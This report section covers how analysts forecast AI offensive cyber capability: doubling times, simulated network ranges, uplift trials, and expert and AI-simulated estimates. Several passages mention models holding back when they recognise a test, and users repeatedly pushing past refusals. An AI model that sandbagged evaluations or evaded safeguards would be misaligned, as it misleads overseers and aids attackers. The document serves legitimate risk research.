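The doubling-time estimates that start in 2024 fall between 4.2 and 5.7 months, although the groups used different tasks. This agreement is some evidence that the trend isn't a quirk of one test. But all the groups used METR's method and tested many of the same models, which weakens the evidence because they share any flaw in the method. The METR figure excludes Mythos Preview, and including it shortens the doubling time only to four months.

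### From a doubling time to a projection

The choice of doubling time matters more the further ahead a modeller looks. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, AISI's two estimates give these 80% time horizons:

| Months ahead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 36 | 6 hours | 54 hours |

After 24 months, the slower rate gives three doublings (16 × 2³ = 128 minutes) and the faster rate gives about 5.1 (16 × 2^5.1 ≈ 550 minutes). The faster projection is twice the slower one after one year and nine times the slower one after three.

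Small errors in the doubling time also grow as the projection extends further ahead. AISI checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the result ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. After 24 months, even this narrow range gives projections from 7.4 to 15.4 hours.

An error in the starting horizon affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If Sonnet 4.5's true horizon was 32 minutes instead of 16, every later milestone would arrive one doubling time earlier, whether it is one year away or five. But depending on which doubling time is used, an eight-hour horizon arrives after 23 months or after 39, and a company or regulator could do a great deal in those 16 months.

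### What distorts the measure

**Token budgets.** A model that can use more tokens can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. Lyptus found that raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, a gain that large would otherwise take ten months.

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. In a later AISI test, a typical run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, far less than the up to $1,000 that even a hobbyist on RAND's scale may spend on an operation. Because recent models benefit most from extra tokens, a fixed limit probably also understates how fast models are improving.

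AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. One or two unusual tasks can therefore substantially change the estimate for the best models. METR has the same problem with its software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, the two ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart.

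**Estimated human times.** If experts overestimate the length of every task by the same proportion, the horizons will be too long but the doubling time will be correct. The doubling time will be wrong if the error differs between short and long tasks, which is likely because researchers more often time people on short tasks and guess for long ones. Suppose a horizon appears to have doubled 3.4 times in 16 months, a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the long tasks really take half as long as the experts thought, the horizon has doubled only 2.4 times, and the true doubling time is 6.7 months. Peters suspected that faulty human times helped explain why the horizons in the 2025 study were so much shorter than METR's for software.

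**Tests that are too easy.** Evaluators can calculate a horizon only if a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Within AISI's token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. Success rates without the limit were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

**Models that suspect a test.** A model that holds back when it recognises a test will score below its real ability. If newer models recognise tests more often, the measured trend will also be flatter than the real one. Tests can also overstate what a model would do in practice, since it may readily attack an obvious exercise but refuse to attack what looks like a real company. Peters planned to read the logs of test runs and improve the prompts so that models had a fair chance to succeed, which would catch some of these cases. AISI's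 doubling times are not corrected for either error.

Most of these problems make AI look less capable than it is, so a measured horizon for a recent model is better read as a minimum for that kind of task. That minimum may not hold for real attacks, because the exercises are self-contained and always have a solution, while a criminal may spend days on a firm that has no weakness they can exploit.

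### Cyber ranges

The first section's ransomware attack on a small firm required a chain of steps across several machines. Short exercises reveal little about whether an AI system can sustain such a chain. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI began building simulated networks, called cyber ranges, partly because risk modelling needed more realistic evidence. Capture-the-flag exercises were too simple and poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders.

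AISI's first two ranges were small networks in which the attacker already had a foothold. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, each narrower than the 14 types of attack step in the MITRE catalogue. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones and three of ten at Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed Cooling Tower, so a developer can change the capability estimate without releasing a new model.

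These success rates are very rough because each is based on only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a true rate from 26% to 88%. The results therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones.

Long chains also make progress look sudden. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at 90% of them would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. A steady improvement in reliability at each step can therefore take a model from almost never finishing to finishing most attempts. Real steps are not independent, and a model can often retry one that fails, but a milder version of this effect is still likely.

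Neither range had defenders, so the model faced no consequences for a noisy attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that compared AI agents with people, concludes that future tests probably need active defenders because AI has become too capable for simpler tests. Tests with active defenders cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A modeller would then need to know how those defenders compare with the ones at a typical target.

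#### Zero Energy

AISI next tested models on a harder network, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The network belongs to a fictional research company, and the attacker has to recover a stored form of the password for the main administrator's account in its research division. AISI gave the models this goal and no hints.

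Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

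The result shows that the best models can find their own way through a fairly well-secured network. They formed hypotheses about the services they met, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. But several conditions favoured the attacker, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
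- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI system responded to alerts.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no passwords.

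Because of the mistake, the test measured what a model can do once it has some access to a network, but showed little about how often it would get that access. This is a serious gap for a risk model. In the invented example in the first section, only one attempt in ten got past the firm's entry point, which made entry the criminals' biggest obstacle. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

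GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours. A modeller can't plot this figure on a chart of time horizons, because it is the model's own running time and time horizons use the time a human expert would need. The result still belongs in a projection as evidence that the best models now complete attacks well beyond AISI's older tests, though it doesn't show how far beyond.

### Which trend to extend

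The choice of which data to fit often matters more than the quality of the fit, and no fitting procedure can settle it. Lyptus's two doubling times come from the same study but lead to very different forecasts. Starting from a horizon of 3.1 hours, the trend since 2019 gives about 17 hours after two years, while the trend since 2024 gives about 57.

The long trend covers many generations of models, so one or two exceptional releases affect it less. But developers changed their methods when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and a modeller who averages across that change assumes that earlier conditions will partly return. Nobody expects developers to give up reasoning models, so the recent trend is the better starting point for a projection of one or two years. It is much less secure for a five-year projection, because developers are more likely to change methods again in that time, which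 could speed up or slow down progress.

A modeller also has to decide whether one trend can represent every part of an attack. AISI's suite covers skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, which matter a great deal for ransomware that enters through a public web application but much less for invoice fraud, where the criminal has to write a convincing message. A separate trend for each skill would fit the risk model better but would rest on less data. Dividing AISI's six longest tasks among three skills, for example, would leave an average of two per skill.

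An exponential forecast with a fixed doubling time assumes that progress neither speeds up nor slows down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models could shorten the wait for the next.

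Progress could also slow. Developers can't increase their spending on computing exponentially forever, and governments or companies may decide to hold back the most dangerous systems. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. That is a fair reading of the tests, but a slowdown would appear in a chart of past models only some time after it began.

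Even a change one year after the starting date would matter. The table again starts from 16 minutes, and the change in the second year is hypothetical.

| First year | Second year | 80% time horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | No change | 2.1 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | Slows to 8 months | 4.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | No change | 9.2 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | Speeds up to 2.35 months | 54 hours |

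The recent record favours the faster paths. In January 2026, when the leading model's 50% time horizon for software was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March it was about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts about AI in general and found that most people had expected too little progress. Todd's own projection of existing trends was also too slow. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare, AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026 and models still exceeded them.

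Many forecasters missed the same acceleration over the same 18 months, though, so their errors are closer to one surprise than to dozens of independent ones. These errors justify giving more weight to fast growth, but not ruling out a slowdown.

A modeller who weights these paths by probability should average the losses rather than the horizons, because losses don't rise in proportion to the horizon. Going from two hours to four might make a whole type of attack possible, while going from 50 hours to 100 might add little. The paths all describe the best models, and AISI finds that open-weight models trail the best models by several months.

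### When a test reaches its ceiling

SaferAI's risk models use scores on two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as risk indicators. Peters notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 already solved about 82% of the Cybench tasks it attempted in late 2025. AISI reports a similar trend in its own exercises, where no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025 and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. Once the best models solve nearly every task, an indicator is saturated. Further improvements in capability no longer change it, so a risk model that relied on it would wrongly show risk levelling off.

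Some testers think even a full score reveals little. David Slater co-founded Armadin, a company that uses AI to probe clients' defences. Its AI agents passed every public hacking test within four weeks, but Slater told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), that researchers were "very far away" from measuring whether AI could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells a more demanding kind of test, but later AISI results suggest the complaint about public tests was right.

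The simplest response is to treat a saturated score as a minimum. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours long, the modeller records a horizon of more than 12 hours and spreads the probability over higher values. This reflects the uncertainty, but the upper end of the risk estimate then depends almost entirely on judgement.

Testers can also build a harder test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% after OpenAI rebuilt it with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new version can again distinguish between models. But the lower score doesn't mean capability declined, so testers have to run some models on both versions to connect the two series of scores. This can fail when results are all-or-nothing, as on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and both Astra models always did. Those success rates show that the Astra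 models did better but not how much more capable they are.

A modeller might instead borrow a trend from elsewhere. METR's doubling time for software tasks is close to AISI's for hacking, and the two fields share many skills, but METR's test is nearly saturated too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will automate programming. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue, partly because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. Cyber risk models have the same problem, since nobody has shown which horizon an AI system needs for a ransomware attack on a small firm. Revenue is an even less direct measure of what a criminal can do, so it can support a forecast of general progress but not replace a test of hacking.

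Testing models on real software avoids a limit of fixed task lists, which stop measuring progress once a model can solve every task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. However, nobody knows how many flaws a product contains, so the number a model finds can't be converted into a success rate.

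Once success rates reach 100%, cost and speed are probably the most useful measures. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Costs depend partly on what a company chooses to charge, so the drop in cost does not purely reflect greater ability. It still directly affects the number of attempts in the risk formula, since $1,000 would pay for two typical runs with the older model and almost six with the newer one.

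## Estimating what a capability does to attackers' success

A time horizon or a test score describes what an AI system can do on prepared tasks. The risk formula requires estimates of how much more often a ransomware gang with that system would break into a firm, and how many more gangs would try. No dataset connects these quantities to time horizons or test scores. Records of failed attacks are scarce, and researchers would also need to know which AI system the attackers used at each step, which victims can seldom tell them. Murray and colleagues point out that there is little data on any harm directly linked to AI, which also makes a finished risk model hard to check.

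Modellers rely on indirect evidence of how much an AI system helps attackers. Researchers can give the AI system to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups attack a test system. They can also let the AI system attack a realistic network by itself, or ask experts to estimate how much it would help a real attacker.

### Trials of people with and without AI

According to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), studies that measure how AI access changes human performance increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing AI models. AISI commissioned one on hacking from RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks on test systems. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini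 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

A modeller should not treat these results as evidence of zero uplift. Suppose that each group had 40 novices, and that 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with either no effect or a doubling of the success rate. The formula also uses a ratio rather than a difference. An 18-point gain multiplies successes by 4.6 if the starting rate is 5%, but only by about 1.4 if it is 50%.

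AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. In a risk model, this uplift would probably increase the number of attackers more than the success rate of existing ones, because it helps people who would otherwise have given up. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Faster work would allow more attempts, but these differences were not significant either. The speed comparisons also leave out everyone who failed, and the people who finish with AI may be less skilled than those who finish without it.

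The AI models' safeguards reduced the measured uplift. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Murray and colleagues assume in their risk models that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. The trial probably understates the uplift for such attackers.

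More seriously, the results were out of date before RAND published them. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model work as an agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. One model exploited progress another had left on a target, so the test may have been slightly easier than intended. But almost none of the human participants completed the harder challenges, even though they had up to eight hours.

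The retest showed that a user's skill matters much less when the AI can do the whole task, but it did not include new participants, so it did not measure how much an agent helps a novice in practice. Future trials will have the same timing problem. If time horizons double every five months, they will roughly double during a trial as long as RAND's, before anyone has analysed the results.

Hacking competitions provide larger samples. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event in November 2025, had 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares the 120 teams using AI agents with the 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. People oversaw the agents on the AI teams, so the comparison measures people and agents working together. The table adds figures from Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still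 out-solved the best AI team* (2026) and from *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by Hack The Box, which hosted the event.

| Measure | AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| Share of teams solving at least one challenge | 1.6 times as high (73% against 46%) |
| Solve rate, all teams | 3.2 times as high |
| Solve rate, top 5% of teams | 1.7 times as high |
| Speed, all teams | 1.4 times as fast |
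| Speed, elite teams | 4.1 times as fast |

A modeller could take an uplift of 1.4 to 4.1 from this one event. The choice also affects which teams seem to benefit. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. But lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in the number of challenges solved. The two findings are compatible if AI mainly helps weak teams solve problems they would otherwise fail, and helps strong teams solve problems faster. In the risk formula, the first effect raises the probability of success and the second raises the number of attempts.

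None of these ratios isolates the uplift from AI, because teams chose whether to use it. At another Hack The Box competition in 2026, 33 of the 54 teams that had registered AI agents finished in the top 100. If strong hackers adopt AI first, part of the gap between users and non-users reflects skill they already had. The AI teams' advantage at NeuroGrid was also limited, because the best of them solved 32 challenges and a human-only team solved all 36.

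### Tests on realistic networks

Researchers can test a new model on AISI's simulated networks within days or weeks of receiving it, which avoids one weakness of trials. But converting a result such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy into a probability of success against real firms requires several more assumptions.

Statistically, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on that network. They give almost no information about the share of other networks the model could break into, because all 12 runs had the same target. Twelve runs on 12 different networks would be much more useful to a risk modeller, even with a few failures, but Zero Energy alone took AISI five months to build.

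It is also unclear whether Zero Energy is easier or harder than a typical target. Help Net Security reports that its software lacked the latest patches and that it had no real users or old, forgotten systems. The missing patches made the attack easier, but the lack of forgotten systems may have made it harder, because such systems often give attackers a way in. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own, but warns that the result is not proof that they can reliably break into any well-secured organisation.

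AISI, which Mathur quotes, lists what an attacker would still have to do outside the test: get around the model's safeguards, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team that is watching. A modeller could write the last two as separate factors:

**P(success) = P(access) × P(control of the network, given access) × P(no effective response)**

Suppose attackers gain access in 10% of attempts, always take control when nobody responds, and finish before anyone stops them 30% of the time. They would then succeed in 3% of attempts. Zero Energy provides evidence only for how often attackers take control when nobody responds. The 10% and 30% are invented, and a modeller has to get the real values from other sources.

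Evasion, which means avoiding detection, is the step that the ranges leave out, and it may also be the one where AI is improving least. Irregular tested OpenAI's models on separate types of task. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. If an attack needed all three and success at each were independent, its success rate would rise from 41% to 52%, and any further gain would have to come from evasion. A modeller who applied the progress on network attacks to every step would overestimate the uplift against a firm with a good security team. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

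These tests may still understate what a criminal could achieve with the same model. AISI said the results could improve with a person steering the agent, a larger budget or better supporting software. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A competent criminal might do well at the steps where the AI is weak, such as choosing a victim or deciding when to stay quiet.

### From a test score to an attack step

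Trials and network tests provide evidence on only a few parts of a few attacks. SaferAI's nine scenarios require an estimate for every risk factor at several levels of AI capability, including levels no system had reached at the time. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate each factor for an attacker whose AI system could solve particular test tasks.

The researchers began by looking for suitable tests among 24 candidates. They wanted tests that AI systems had not yet mastered, that other researchers trusted, and that had realistic tasks, consistent scoring and an order of difficulty. Many candidates failed because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model to grade the answers. The researchers chose two:

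- **Cybench** has 40 capture-the-flag tasks in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. The researchers used it mainly for risk factors that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools.
- **BountyBench** has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The AI system has to detect, exploit or patch them. The researchers used it mainly for factors that depend on exploiting real software.

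The researchers then ordered the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they used the fastest human team's time on each task. This is a rough guide, because a tedious task can take a long time without being hard, and the fastest team may have been unusually good at one type of problem. BountyBench has no comparable figure, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: scoring their difficulty, estimating how long a person would need, repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly removing the hardest. They combined the four rankings by giving each task points for its position in each, and an expert checked part of the final order.

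Five tasks from each test, ranging from easy to hard, served as levels of capability. Experts had to assume that an AI system at one level could also solve every easier task, but a real model may solve a hard cryptography problem and fail an easier web task. An analyst therefore has to decide which level best represents a model's score. For the best AI of late 2025, Murray and colleagues chose levels to match scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

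For the ransomware attack on a small firm, one question might be how likely a well-known criminal group is to obtain administrator rights, given that it already has an ordinary user's access to the firm's systems and an AI system that can solve BountyBench tasks up to a certain difficulty. The next question would be about the following step, assuming the group had obtained those rights.

Each question is conditional on earlier success because firms where one step works are often firms where the next one works too. Suppose half of all firms are weak, with an 80% success rate at every step, and half are strong, with a 20% rate. The average is 50% per step, so multiplying the averages gives 25% for a two-step attack. The correct figure is 34%, because most attackers who complete the first step are inside weak firms, where the second is also likely to work. For a ten-step attack, multiplying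 the averages gives 0.1%, while the correct figure is 5.4%.

Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each step's chance of success assuming only that the previous step succeeded. Because one failed step ends the attack, experts have to understand that all the earlier steps succeeded too. In this example, an expert who considered only the previous step would give 68% for each step after the first, which would put the ten-step attack's chance of success at 1.6%.

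For some steps, an attacker has several methods available. If two methods each have a 30% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the step succeeds 30% of the time when the attacker can try only one, and 51% of the time when the attacker can try both (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Murray and colleagues' models can represent either case. An AI system that only saved time could still raise the success rate by letting the attacker try the second method, but a modeller who fixed the number of methods in advance would miss this.

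To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Leaving out one such step makes little difference, since raising its success rate from 85% to 100% would multiply the attack's overall success rate by at most 1.18. But if an attack had five steps at 85%, raising them all to 100% would multiply its overall success rate by 2.25.

The weakest part of the estimate is often the match between the test and the attack step. Neither test measures social engineering, the deception of people to obtain money or access, but Murray and colleagues had to use one of the two even for steps that depend on social engineering. An expert estimating how much AI would help with a phishing message therefore has to infer it from how well a program can exploit software. Experts told SaferAI that some of the tasks had little to do with the steps they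 were estimating.

### What the nine experts answered

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. The experts who accepted may be more interested in AI, or more worried about it, than those who declined. With only nine people, a single unusual answer can also change the average considerably.

Murray and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first made estimates alone and gave reasons for them. The experts then discussed their differences in an online meeting run by people with strong forecasting records. Afterwards, each expert privately gave a final set of estimates. The discussion lets experts correct misunderstandings and share evidence, while estimating in private reduces the pressure to agree with the most senior or confident person.

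For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the probability that the true value lies between those two. For example, an expert might put the chance of gaining administrator rights at 60%, with a range of 40% to 75% and 80% confidence. People asked for a 90% interval tend to give one that is too narrow. Letting them choose a range and then state their confidence in it is meant to reduce that error. The researchers can then fit a probability distribution to the answers.

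The scenario had ten risk factors and five levels of capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates of four numbers each in both rounds. SaferAI estimated that one scenario takes $10,000 and eight weeks of work. That is cheap for a study that might inform a major decision, but repeating it for nine scenarios every time AI systems improve would be expensive.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly level. This may reflect real uncertainty about what very capable AI would do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be partly an effect of the scale, because a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit.

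Differences between experts' probability estimates still matter, even when the experts agree more closely. Two experts who put the chance of entry at 5% and 10% are only five percentage points apart, but the second expert's expected loss is twice the first's if their other estimates are the same.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure of their estimates when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A correlation near 1 would mean that the expert gave wider ranges when further from the rest. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence. They were not necessarily wrong, since one expert may know something that the other eight don't. But a modeller can't treat one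 person's 80% range as equivalent to another's.

Some estimates looked like mistakes. One expert put a risk factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate at every level of capability, but may have judged the test irrelevant to that factor. The discussion between rounds is supposed to catch such problems, and a simple automatic warning when an estimate falls below the baseline would catch more.

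The estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. BountyBench uses real software, so experts may have found it more informative about real attacks. But its five chosen tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty, which would make one level on BountyBench a bigger improvement than one level on Cybench. Asking the same experts to estimate the same risk factor from both tests, using tasks of similar difficulty, would help separate the two explanations.

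### AI systems in place of experts

Because human estimates were so expensive, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the uplift in the other eight scenarios. They described five imaginary experts with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each of them. The model first broke a test task into its parts and judged their difficulty, then worked through how an AI system with that ability could help an attacker. A human expert reviewed the values to remove implausible ones.

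The researchers compared the estimates of the model's simulated experts with those of the nine human experts on the small-firm ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

The gap in quantities matters because the formula multiplies three of them, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. If simulated experts give half the human figure for each, the estimated loss is an eighth of the human one. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the human experts are right, the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts probably understate the risk. But the nine humans' estimates could be too high, and the comparison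 can't show which group is closer to the truth.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. One model playing five roles is likely to rely on the same knowledge and assumptions each time, so agreement among the roles is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. A modeller who treated the two as equally strong would report too narrow a range. Using models from several developers would add some variety, though they are trained on much of the same text.

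In some cases, the simulated experts predicted less risk from a more capable AI system. These estimates must be wrong, because the question stated that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have based their estimates on each task's relevance to the attack step, giving a low estimate when a harder task was less relevant. Some tasks may also have been ranked as harder when they were actually easier.

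A modeller could force the estimates to rise with capability, but this would hide any errors in the ranking. The human experts' estimates mostly did rise, but the experts saw all the tasks together and may have felt that their answers had to increase. Showing experts one task at a time, in random order, would test whether they really are more consistent.

### Whether to estimate the parts or the total

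Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether experts should estimate all these parts. He would instead show them everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage it will probably do in a year. Experts could still explain their reasoning and build models, but the final estimate would come from their overall judgement rather than a fixed formula.

Roger's main argument is that the formula leaves out feedback, such as how profits affect the number of attackers and how losses affect defence. Governments or AI companies may also step in if the damage becomes severe. People can account for all of this when estimating total damage, but not when estimating one step of one attack.

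SaferAI's researchers accept that their models treat the risk factors as independent and hold defences fixed. But they argue that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that broad ones may lead each expert to imagine a different situation. They also cite older research in which people gave better estimates after breaking a problem into parts, though they acknowledge that it may not apply to models like theirs. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which a defender could not learn from a single figure for total damage. In the small-firm scenario, for example, the experts' answers implied that obtaining an administrator's rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading between machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of late 2025.

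The feedback argument is strong for large changes in capability. If AI doubles the success rate of an attack and nothing else changes, losses double. If the higher profits also attract 50% more attackers, losses triple. If firms then respond by halving the success rate, losses end up only 50% above the baseline. The independent formula gives the same answer in all three cases. But an expert who estimates the total has to weigh these effects informally, and other people can't tell whether the estimate includes them or how large the expert thought they were.

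Roger is also sceptical of the agreement that narrow questions produce, because experts who agree on every part but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modeller's formula hides this. SaferAI's researchers answer that experts who disagree about the total may only have had different scenarios in mind. Both explanations are plausible, and the results don't fully support either. Even when asked narrow questions, experts did not agree on the number of attackers or the damage they do, and they sometimes interpreted the questions differently.

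Direct estimates have their own serious problem, because experts may not know how large current losses are. Published estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime differ by a factor of about a thousand, and an expert who starts from the wrong one will give a poor forecast even if they understand AI perfectly. Giving every expert the same baseline would help, as would asking for a percentage increase instead of a dollar amount.

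A modeller can also combine the two methods by asking an expert to estimate the new success rate first, and then the number of attackers given that rate. This would capture the effect of higher profits while keeping the estimates separate. SaferAI's researchers note that modelling such links between estimates requires additional ones, which might be poor and would add to the experts' work. A modeller could limit both problems by adding only the two or three links most likely to change the result, such as those from profit to the number of attackers and from losses to spending on defence.

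An easy check would be to multiply each expert's own estimates together, show the expert the result, and ask whether it is believable. If most experts rejected their results and gave similar reasons, the formula would probably be missing something important. If most accepted them, Roger's objection would be much weaker, although some experts might accept a figure simply because it came from their own answers.

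Only real outcomes can show which method is more accurate. Researchers could randomly assign experts to estimate either the parts or the total, giving both groups the same scenario, baseline and description of the AI systems available to attackers. Both groups would forecast something that will be counted within a year, such as ransomware claims by an insurer's clients with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers would then score the forecasts, penalising ranges that missed the result or were needlessly wide. They would need to repeat this for many types of attack, because one unusual year could favour either method by luck.

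SaferAI's researchers say they would like to use both approaches and check one against the other, but have lacked the time and money. Halstead and Righetti's worm survey used both, but such large attacks are too rare to show soon which estimate was better. Even if one approach proved clearly better for ordinary ransomware, it might not be better for much more capable AI. One-year forecasts mostly test how well experts judge small changes from current conditions, while the feedback Roger describes would matter most after a large change.

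## Estimating when different attackers get the capability

When modellers estimate how much an AI system would help an attacker, they assume the attacker has it. To calculate losses for a particular year, they also have to estimate when each group of attackers gets such a system, which is rarely as soon as it exists. Public users of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, don't get the version without safeguards that AISI tested on Zero Energy.

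An attacker can use a closed model through its developer's service, but the developer may accept only approved customers, and safeguards may block harmful requests. The attacker can instead download an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, but it is usually several months behind closed models. Either way, the attacker needs time to put the model to use, money to run it and a reason to attack.

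### Restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through the Project Glasswing programme. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious attackers had similar models.

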